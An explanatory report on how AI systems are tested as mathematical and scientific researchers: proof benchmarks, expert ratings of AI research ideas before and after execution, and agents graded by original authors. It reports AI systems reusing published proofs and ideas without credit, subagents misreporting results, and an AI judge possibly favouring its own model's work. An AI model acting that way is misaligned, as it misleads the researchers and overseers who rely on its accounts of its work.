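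Some errors were easier to expose. Momus's answer to problem 4 began with two inequalities about a pair of four-dimensional boxes. A referee noted that scaling both boxes by a factor of c multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵. Because the two sides grow at different rates, the inequalities can't hold for boxes of every size.

Referees found problems with citations in more than half of the 39 answers, but under the rules such problems could lower a correct and comprehensible proof by at most one grade, to minor revisions. On problem 1, all five reports on the UCLA and ChatGPT answers recommended minor revisions because the answers didn't credit similar published arguments, especially those of the mathematician Dan Turetsky. On problem 5, ProofCouncil didn't cite an important paper where it used that paper's result, yet all three referees called its answer essentially flawless.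 The June grades therefore don't show how well a system credited earlier work.

The referees also couldn't tell from the finished proofs whether the models had relied on Turetsky's papers. One referee thought it "reasonably likely", partly because the title of one of the papers shared keywords with the problem.

### Correct answers with borrowed ideas

The clearest case of borrowing was problem 2, from Richard Schwartz of Brown University. In 2025 he published a proof that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a smooth Möbius band, a loop with a half-twist. He had worked on the question off and on for about four years, and it had been open for almost 50. For First Proof he restated it for surfaces made of flat triangles that can stretch and shrink, so that nobody could simply quote his theorem. Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew his proof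 to solve the new version fairly quickly, and wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own.

All three systems that passed had adapted Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of it line by line and kept his terminology and labels without citing him. The organisers say a journal would probably have rejected a human author immediately for this. UCLA's answer cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited. He was well qualified to spot the borrowing but not a neutral judge of it. The answers still show a useful skill, since the systems had to recognise that his proof was relevant and translate it to a different setting.

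ProofCouncil's answer to problem 3 was original but incomplete. In the problem, a set of non-negative weights adds up to 1, and each weight is kept independently with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the kept weights total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. With three equal weights, p = 0.4 fails because the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two weights are kept, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

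Nobody knows the full answer. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, proved that the condition holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a well-known conjecture, and they suspect that it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil missed this connection, which Milojević and Sudakov considered the main idea, but proved that the condition holds when p is 1/n for any whole number n, or 2/n for any whole number n from 6 upwards. The second family appears to be new and includes values such as 2/7, far larger than 10⁻⁴⁶. All three referees recommended minor revisions and judged the work novel. However, it adds no more to the pass count than the borrowed proofs for problem 2.

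The referees were most impressed by ProofCouncil's answer to problem 5, which cost $313. The three mathematicians who contributed the problem had needed four or five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil showed that the push at zero changes the system only slightly. Any outcome that has zero probability in the long-run pattern without the push also has zero probability with it, which implies that there can't be two patterns. The human proof had established a weaker property by a different method. ProofCouncil's proof relies on techniques from the last few years, so it doesn't fit the description one mathematician gave Scientific American after the first batch, when he said the correct AI solutions he had seen had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics".

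Experts can also disagree about how difficult a problem was. The contributors of problem 1 took several days to find their example, but a referee said that someone who knew Turetsky's work and a related paper well enough could have done it in a few hours. Some problems may therefore be much easier for a system that has absorbed most of the literature than they were for their contributors.

First Proof doesn't test whether AI can come up with good questions or definitions, and the organisers say they have no concrete proposal for measuring this. Problem 7 shows how much that leaves out. The task was to determine whether a certain space, built from ways of pairing up letters in a word, can always be shrunk to a point. All four systems correctly answered no and gave counterexamples. Sucharit Sarkar, who contributed the problem, says the novelty was in defining the space. Once he and his coauthors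 had done that, they spent two or three hours trying to prove a related property, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately.

### New models in October

The June scores are already out of date. The organisers tested five systems on a third batch of ten problems between 2 and 5 October, and 30 referees graded the answers a few days later. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a missing citation no longer affected the mark for correctness.

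The correctness score ran from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. A wrong proof could lose marks, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system should submit only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A system that can judge its own work can therefore spare the referees many bad proofs.

| System | Main model | Passes out of 10 |
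|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined to answer five of the problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which tested another system on the same problems. Siege therefore passed three of the five it attempted. Humanize, the only system built on a model whose weights anyone can download, made major errors in every answer. The reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, one of the models the organisers had tried in February.

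First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. OpenAI's model did improve from five to seven, but ProofCouncil passed only six in June, so the claim seems to include the answer to problem 6 that ProofCouncil never produced. Costs also fell, from $117 to $36 for OpenAI's model and from about $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil.

Ten problems are too few to measure the improvement precisely. A system with a 60% chance of passing each problem would score five or fewer 37% of the time and seven or more 38% of the time, so a rise from five to seven could be luck. The new problems could have longer human proofs, up to 12 pages, but they may still have been easier or harder for AI. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey whose authors include nine people behind UCLA's June system, advises against pooling the two batches because both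 the problems and the scoring changed.

Writing and citation improved less than correctness. Referees judged the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 answers and 7 of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil passed nine problems on correctness, but about a third of its answers had a negative average score for exposition.

First Proof plans to release another batch of new problems in January 2027. Developers can keep testing systems on the old ones, but without referees they need another way to grade the answers. In the *Continual Graph Memory* test, a language model compared each answer with the published one but didn't review the proofs. This takes much less work than refereeing, but on a question like problem 7 in June, where the correct answer was "no", it could pass a completely wrong argument that reached the same answer.

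## Research ideas rated before and after they were tried

Even a close reading of a research proposal doesn't reveal whether the proposed method will work, yet supervisors and funders have to choose between proposals before anyone has tried them. Two linked experiments led by Chenglei Si at Stanford University compared experts' ratings of AI and human research ideas before and after people carried out the ideas.

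### Ratings on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 specialists in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, to write one research idea each. All the ideas were about prompting, or ways of instructing a language model without retraining it, and they covered seven topics, such as reducing bias and writing better code.

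For each human idea, the team took an AI idea on the same topic from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. The agent looked up related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. It expanded those 200 or so into full proposals and ranked them in a tournament of paired comparisons. Si picked a second set of 49 AI ideas by hand.

A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small test, experts trying to identify the AI proposals did no better than chance. The 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews, scoring each idea from 1 to 10 without knowing its source.

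The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, the hand-picked AI ideas 5.81 and the human ideas 4.84. A score of 5 means that an idea isn't different enough from existing work for a new paper, and 6 means that it probably is. The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones.

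The comparison favoured the AI in one respect, because the best of its thousands of drafts were set against a single idea from each person. Most of the writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) recommends that such studies report how many ideas a system generated and how it selected them, as Si's team did.

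The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When the team split each idea's reviewers in half, the two halves agreed on whether the idea belonged near the top or the bottom 56.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and reviewers of finished conference papers agree more often.

### 43 ideas carried out

In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from their preferred topics, 19 of them human and 24 AI-generated. The researchers had three months to carry out the ideas, and spent an average of 113 hours per human idea and 94 per AI idea. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the method. Each researcher produced code and a four-page paper, and 58 reviewers then wrote 181 blind reviews.

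| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | Extra loss for AI ideas | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 | 0.004 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if AI and human ideas lost the same amount. All four p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

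On the effectiveness scale, a 6 before the ideas were tried meant a decent chance of beating existing methods by a moderate margin. Afterwards, a 3 meant the method was about as good as existing ones, and a 5 meant mixed results. So reviewers had expected a typical AI idea to bring a moderate improvement, but it brought little or none. The human ideas did about as well as reviewers had expected, but still not very well, since an overall score of 4 means rejection at a major conference.

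The "extra loss" is the AI ideas' original lead plus their final deficit, which for excitement is 1.25 + 0.59 = 1.84. Only the original lead is statistically significant by itself. The human ideas finished ahead on all four measures, but none of those differences was significant when the team treated each idea as one data point. Three were significant when the team counted every review separately, but that test overstates the evidence because reviews of the same project aren't independent. The experiment is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

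Luck may also have enlarged the drop. The AI ideas had led on expected effectiveness by 1.17 among the 43 ideas that people carried out, but by less than 0.5 among all the ideas in the 2024 experiment. With the smaller lead, the AI ideas' extra loss would have been about 1.1 instead of 1.83, and might not have been significant in such a small sample.

### Flaws that emerged during the work

Many of the first reviewers rated the ideas assuming they would work. One wrote of an AI-generated idea for reducing bias, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper".

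Rating ideas as if they will work favours risky ones. Suppose an ambitious idea deserves a 7 if it works and a 3 if it fails, and has a 25% chance of working. Its expected score is 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 3 = 4. A modest idea that deserves a 5.5 if it works and a 3 if it fails, with a 60% chance of working, has an expected score of 4.5. A reviewer who assumes both will work will prefer the ambitious idea, although the modest one has the higher expected score.

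Researchers found other problems only when they tried to follow the plans. One AI proposal called for a dataset that doesn't exist. A reviewer had been excited about another, on adapting a model's answers to different cultures, because native speakers would judge the results. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer complained that it was hard to tell whether the answers had really improved. Researchers replaced a planned human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' ratings still fell significantly more than the human ideas' ratings.

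Reviewers also found more to criticise in the finished experiments, including missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and, in one case, a method that barely improved on a simple prompt asking the model to be empathetic. Some of these faults could be due to the person who did the work. But poor execution probably doesn't explain the difference, because reviewers gave the two groups almost identical scores for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea.

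The first reviewers had complained that some AI ideas had vague steps, unsuitable datasets or unrealistic assumptions. But they evidently gave practical problems little weight, since their overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with their scores for excitement and only 0.10 with their scores for feasibility.

### Experts who looked for the source

The AI ideas' novelty score fell by a point after the ideas were tried, although trying an idea can't change whether someone else had it first. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, give a reason to think the original scores were too high. They told 13 experts to assume that 50 AI research documents contained plagiarism and to look for the sources. The documents were 36 new proposals made with Si's software, four AI proposals that Si's team had published as examples, and ten papers by the automated system The AI Scientist.

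The experts used a scale from 1, for a completely original method, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers part by part. A score of 4 meant that a significant portion of the method came from two or three papers without credit. Of the 50 documents, 18 (36%) scored 4 or 5. The source papers' authors confirmed 12 of these (24% of all documents), and Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors for the other six. The instruction to presume plagiarism may have made the experts too suspicious, since in four cases the source papers' authors lowered a score by at least two points.

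One of the confirmed cases was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal from the 2024 experiment for estimating how confident a language model should be in its answers. Si's reviewers had given it an average overall score of 6, just above the bar for a major conference. Gupta and Pruthi's experts matched each part of its method to the same 2023 paper. For example, that paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" was called a "resonance graph" in the proposal.

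Si's review form encouraged reviewers to search for earlier work, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers. But reviewers spent an average of only 32 minutes on each review, during which they also had to judge feasibility, effectiveness and excitement, and nobody had told them to suspect copying. Reviewers in most other settings have no more reason to suspect it.

Software can't yet reliably detect when a paper reuses an earlier paper's ideas. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers, then tested whether various tools could identify the originals. Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker, found none of the 36 they tried. GPT-4o recognised 68.5% of the disguised papers when it had to search the literature for the original, and 89% when it was given the original. As with the rediscovered Erdős solutions, much of the difficulty is in finding the right earlier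 paper.

Nobody checked human proposals in the same way, so the 24% doesn't show that AI copies more than people do. Reviewers in 2024 described several human ideas as small changes to existing techniques. Newer systems do seem to rely heavily on combining existing ideas. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra classified 78.4% of the ideas from automated researchers as combinations of elements from their reference papers. A manual check of 20 ideas found this pattern in 17, but not in the corresponding human ideas. A combination can still be new, but reviewers disagree on questions such as whether it is new enough for a paper.

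Current models' ratings of novelty also differ. In *rTaste* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each searched the literature and assessed the same 415 AI-proposed experiments. Claude classified 93% of them as distinct from existing work, and GPT classified 72%. Their agreement was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Can experts predict what will work?

The execution experiment gives little sign that ratings made beforehand picked out the best AI ideas, which they could have done even if they were too generous to AI ideas as a group. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so the ideas rated most exciting beforehand tended to be rated slightly less exciting than the others after execution. With only 24 AI ideas, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.4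 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship. Disagreement among reviewers also pushes such correlations towards zero.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested more directly how well experts predict results. They showed 25 language-processing researchers pairs of methods from recent papers and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%. Even counting only the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, accuracy was only 60%.

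The experts agreed with their own group's majority 75.1% of the time, which is weak evidence of a shared sense of what works. Five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps decide the majority.

These results may understate what experts can do. Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each. With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be from 35% to 63%.

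The outcomes were still partly predictable. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding papers. It chose correctly on 64.4% of the pairs the experts had seen, and on 77% of the full set of 1,585. Without the training, GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing. The trained system was 63.6% accurate on unpublished projects from Si's execution experiment, which it could not have seen before. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a much smaller model reached 77.1% on a similar task after training. A written idea therefore seems to contain clues about its chances of success that experts miss or weigh badly.

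### Newer models, but no new projects

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and Si's team chose prompting because it needs little computing and suits short projects. The findings may not apply to research that takes years or involves training large models, let alone to other sciences.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent study. It cites only Si's work when discussing how expert ratings changed once people had carried out the ideas. The team gave six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with papers people published in 2026. The proposals often addressed the same problems as the papers, but rarely with the same methods. On the study's measure of shared ideas, they scored about 18% as high as human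 papers do when compared with one another.

Blinded experts rated the AI proposals below the published papers, with the largest gap in expected success. The human work in this comparison was much stronger than in the 2024 study, whose result this seems to reverse. Published papers have passed a long selection process, whereas Si's writers spent an average of five and a half hours on their ideas. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), graduate students compared proposals by a small, specially trained model with proposals derived from published papers. Each side won 25 of the 60 comparisons, and ten were ties.

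The experts in Zhong and colleagues' study gave their lowest ratings to the AI proposals that matched no human paper. *HindSight* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 200 AI ideas. The ones an AI judge considered more novel were less likely to match later papers. Neither study carried out the unmatched ideas, so some may still be good ideas that people have overlooked. Testing them would take something like the hundred hours per idea that Si's researchers spent.

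## Research papers graded by people who had worked on the same question

Si and colleagues' reviewers rated the AI ideas lower after people had tried them. Agents can now run the experiments and write the paper too, so someone has to grade the finished paper. An obvious choice is the reviewers at a scientific conference, who judge papers without knowing who wrote them.

### Two accepted papers

In 2025 Sakana, the company behind the AI CUDA Engineer, sent three papers by its system The AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Kirgis and colleagues report that one paper scored above the acceptance threshold and that Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The same year, the company Intology announced that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People had helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally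 and answer the conference's reviewers.

Conference decisions depend heavily on who happens to review a paper. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, measured this in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Those two figures are consistent if each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers, or 250 out of 1,000. If the committees disagreed on 250 papers, the first alone would accept 125 and the second alone would accept another 125, so each would reject half of the papers the other accepted. Two committees that each chose 250 papers at random would disagree on about 375. Reviewers therefore do much better than chance, but a single acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is good.

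Because acceptance is partly random, a developer who submits ten weak papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, has a 65% chance of at least one acceptance to announce. Sakana disclosed that it had submitted three papers, which helps, but one acceptance in three is consistent with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

Submissions have grown so quickly that conferences use software to assign papers, often to reviewers with little experience of the topic. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line.

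### The original authors as graders

Kirgis and colleagues used a different method, called a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question from a finished but unpublished paper. The agent writes its own paper, and the researchers who wrote the original grade it as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the researchers' answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

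The team ran this test on two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The first, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about personas, the stable patterns in how a language model behaves. Developers can change a persona by training the model a little more, which alters its weights, or by adjusting the signals inside the model while it runs. The agent had to find out whether changes to the weights could serve as directions in a "trait space" for measuring and combining traits. It also had to test whether these changes affected some behaviour it hadn't trained.

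The second paper, from the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables. Given a table of past patients and their diagnoses, for example, such a model can predict diagnoses for new patients. If the new patients come from a different population, the predictions can get worse without any warning. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, but not in response to harmless changes such as a switch to different units. The design also had to exploit something special about this type of model.

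Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had five days, $3,000 in model credits, time on rented GPUs and access to the web. Each could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper and a NeurIPS review form. People fixed a software bug, granted a sixth day and asked for a more readable rewrite, but they didn't help with the research.

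### Two clear rejections

David Africa graded the personas paper and Viet Nguyen the TabPFN paper.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1–4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1–4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1–6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence (1–5) | 4 | 5 |

Africa found the choice of experiments bizarre. The agent had no principled reason for choosing the five traits it studied (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and its results didn't extend to a larger set of ten. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. Suppose a developer trains a model on text full of words like "wonderful" and then measures its cheerfulness by how often it uses such words. The score will rise even if the model has only learned to use those words. Africa also saw little use for the method, since the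 agent's own results showed that, in a fair comparison, changing the weights worked no better than adjusting the model's internal signals.

Nguyen objected mainly to the logic of the TabPFN paper. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent then proposed an alarm that didn't use the model's internals. Nguyen recognised it as either one published method or part of another. On artificial data it beat two established detectors. On real data its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (0.5 is chance), and the agent didn't compare it with those detectors there.

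Both graders were impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' ability to run hundreds of hours of GPU experiments, and they said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa singled out a result about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it behave badly more generally. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. He thought this was significant mainly because researchers would expect the opposite. Nguyen said the signals the agent had rejected don't work in his experience either, so its individual negative results were probably right even though its general conclusion didn't follow.

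### Six approaches in 14 hours

The TabPFN agent tested six approaches in small experiments and rejected all of them within the first 14 hours. It then settled on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for couldn't exist. More than 100 hours remained before the original deadline, but the agent never went back to looking for such a detector.

The engineering went much better. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. It then sent its first draft to the AI reviewers and went through ten rounds of revision, each ending in a "weak reject". A replication on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

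The agent declared the work finished with 3.5 hours left. After the team granted the extra day, it submitted a final version two hours before the new deadline. Its own reviewer still recommended a weak reject, and it had left 59% of its model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures across the two runs. The agents misjudged what a publishable paper needs, responded unimaginatively to criticism, failed to abandon dead ends, managed their time and money badly, and lost track of their instructions. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The personas agent spent about $1,130 of its $3,000 and the TabPFN agent about $1,235, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

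Small experiments are especially dangerous when an agent gives up easily. If a good idea has a 40% chance of showing a clear effect in a small test, an agent that drops ideas after one failure will throw away 60% of its good ones. The agents had enough money to run three independent tests before giving up on an idea, which would reduce that loss to 22%.

The personas agent did sometimes respond to criticism with new work. After its paper was rejected in the first AI review, it ran stronger experiments, and a fair comparison with a rival method overturned its main claim. It used the extra day to test a new method for nine hours on three GPUs, and reported that the method failed. The test design may also have encouraged weak papers, because the agents had to submit something. In First Proof's third batch, by contrast, a system could leave a problem blank without losing marks.

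The agents were more honest than many people would have expected. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and logs and found no invented results in the final papers. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught the error each time.

### AI reviewers that found the same faults

The agents' own AI reviewers had already pointed out most of the faults that Africa and Nguyen found.

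| Paper | Human grader | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The traits look hand-picked | The traits are the easiest possible case |
| Personas | The word-list measure is weak and possibly circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of the trait |
| TabPFN | A few failed signals can't show that none would work | Six failed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage |
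| TabPFN | The alarm copies earlier methods | The methods are off the shelf and largely confirm what people already believed |

The AI reviewers listed these serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa complained that the resulting prose was so hedged that he often couldn't tell what the agent had done. If a reviewer says that an experiment can't support a paper's main claim, rewording the claim won't make the paper worth publishing, though it may make it more accurate.

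The AI reviewers were also too lenient. The agents' own reviewers mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the human graders rejected outright. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited this in their final reports, although the other reviewers disagreed. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation".

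Newer models seem to have similar trouble deciding what matters. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 by having teams of biologists work with it. The company's report, quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and the relative importance of technical details.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result for AI reviewers in *MLR-Bench*. They recruited ten machine learning experts to review AI-generated research, and found that an AI judge agreed with an expert about as well as two experts agreed with each other. But the NeurIPS experiments suggest that this may not be a high standard. The benchmark's two AI judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also disagreed about experiments run by Claude Code, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the experiments much higher scores than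 Gemini did. It may have favoured its own model's work, or it may give higher scores in general.

### Could either kind of grader recognise a good paper?

Both of the agents' papers were poor, so an AI reviewer that rejected everything would have got both verdicts right. A useful reviewer that passes 90% of good papers and 5% of poor ones would also have about a 90% chance of rejecting both. The two reviewers would probably give the same verdicts, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which kind they had.

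The human graders, Africa and Nguyen, gave detailed reasons for their grades, which is good evidence that they weren't rejecting papers automatically. But the study can't show how they would have treated an excellent paper by an agent. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, had their own answers to the same questions, and coauthored the study. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team that ran the experiments, also coauthored the original TabPFN paper.

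Africa's review contains a hint of the preference one might expect. In a side comment he said he wouldn't include in a real review, he wrote that the agent's work "basically misses the point of our paper". Missing that point isn't necessarily a fault, because the agent had never seen the paper and there may be several good ways to answer the question.

But most of the objections don't depend on such a preference. Anyone can see that a paper is too long or that it draws a universal conclusion from a few failures. The AI reviewers, which had no rival method to defend, raised many of the same problems. The graders' experience also helped them. Nguyen recognised the earlier methods behind the agent's alarm and knew that the agent had rewritten a competing detector whose code was already public. A conference reviewer from another area might have missed both.

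A better test would give outside specialists both the agent's paper and the human one without saying which was which. It would show whether the graders could recognise good work, and how they scored the human paper under the same conditions. The writing style might reveal which paper was the agent's, but a model could rewrite both in the same style, as Si's team did with research proposals.

Two papers are also a very small sample. A system that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row 25% of the time. The low grades are more informative than the number of failures, since neither paper was close to acceptance. But both questions came from the same kind of empirical research, and agents may do better on research that needs less creativity.

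Nobody asked a human researcher to answer the same questions in six days with $3,000. The researchers who did the original work spent months on it and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unspent and that the graders objected to which experiments the agents chose, not how many they ran. This is a good answer to the claim that the agents needed more resources, but it doesn't show how a person would have done under the same limits.

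### What twelve coauthors expected

Before sharing any results, the team asked twelve coauthors who work on AI research, evaluation or policy to estimate the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. The coauthors knew the details of the scaffold but not the research questions. Their median estimate was 30%. Two people put it at 10% or less, and one put it at 95%.

Seven of the twelve correctly expected any failure to come mainly from a lack of creativity or judgement. The twelve were much too pessimistic about engineering. Nine expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in OpenClaw. Seven expected agents to select results that made their findings look better, but the agents mostly abandoned attractive claims in favour of negative ones.

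These forecasts are useful because results often seem obvious afterwards. They are also a reason for caution about the explanation, because people who expect poor judgement may be more likely to find it in a long log. Some of the core team are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive rate. The coauthors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got locked into their first conclusions.

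### Would a better scaffold have helped?

A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology's essay about the study objected that the study had tested OpenClaw as much as Claude. The reader argued that managing a budget, remembering goals and deciding when to stop exploring seem like tasks the scaffold should handle. Of the coauthors asked in advance whether a stronger scaffold could fix a failure, three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no.

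A bug in OpenClaw forced the team to reset the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the personas agent's five times, and each reset erased some of the agent's memory. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because they saw no difference in quality between the two papers. The TabPFN paper got the lower grade, but the papers addressed different questions and had different graders, so this is very weak evidence that the resets did harm.

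The team's main reply is a second attempt at the TabPFN question, using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent had the opposite problem with money, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, so it had little left for a large experiment or for writing the paper. It found a real dataset in which the population had changed, whereas the Claude agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But the team judged that its paper again made no novel contribution, and reports no grade from Nguyen.

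This second attempt makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone was to blame. But it changed the model and the scaffold together, so it can't separate their effects. The team could separate them by running the same model in both scaffolds and both models in the same scaffold. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that it is generally hard to tell which component is responsible when an agent improves or gets worse.

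Improving the scaffold was difficult. After two trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues gave the logs to the newer model Claude Fable 5 and asked it to fix the problems. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, a mistake similar to the agents' own. Letting Opus 4.8 reason for longer had a clearer benefit. In the trial runs, which used no extended reasoning, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the graders.

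The team plans to repeat the test with more papers, better scaffolds and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. It had apparently not published any results by early December 2026. AI as Normal Technology also wants people who disagree with the core team to help run future evaluations.

A related test from October used more recent models but kept a numerical score. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method that could match one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own previous mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved at most 15% of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. Even with a score, the agents struggled to find a good new idea, though this test also covered only one paper.

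*Into the Unknown* (2026) extends the approach to 15 open problems. In each case a scientist proposes a follow-up to their own paper and says in advance what would count as success. Agents must submit their code and logs with the finished paper, and a separate rubric covers the integrity of the work. Setting the conditions beforehand should make it harder for a grader to reject a good answer just because the agent reached it in an unexpected way.

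Agents can still speed up research a lot without passing such tests. METR recently estimated that AI was making AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times faster, according to thezvi. By Amdahl's law, agents could produce that speedup by doing 47% of the work instantly while people did the rest at their usual pace. So they could save researchers a lot of engineering time even if they couldn't help choose what to study or recognise when an idea had failed.

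## Research papers checked against their own code and logs

David Africa and Viet Nguyen knew their research questions well, but each graded only one paper. *Into the Unknown*, from October 2026, covers 135 papers that nine agents wrote on 15 follow-up questions. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, set the questions, in fields from plasma physics to quantum computing. An AI judge then compared each paper with the agent's code and logs.

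About half of the questions have no score to improve. One such question is how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its answer becomes wrong. For these, the agent must first work out which experiment would answer the question.

The agents had the original paper with its code and data, internet access and no time limit. For six of the questions they also had eight H200 chips. When an agent stopped, the software could restart it and have it check whether its work was finished, up to five times.

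### Three checks and a rubric

"Is this good science?" is too vague a question to grade consistently. The benchmark replaces it with three checks:

- *Integrity*: the agent did the work that the paper describes, and the reported numbers match the records.
- *Completeness*: the paper, code and required records are all there.
- *Sufficiency*: the work meets the conditions that the scientist set for success.

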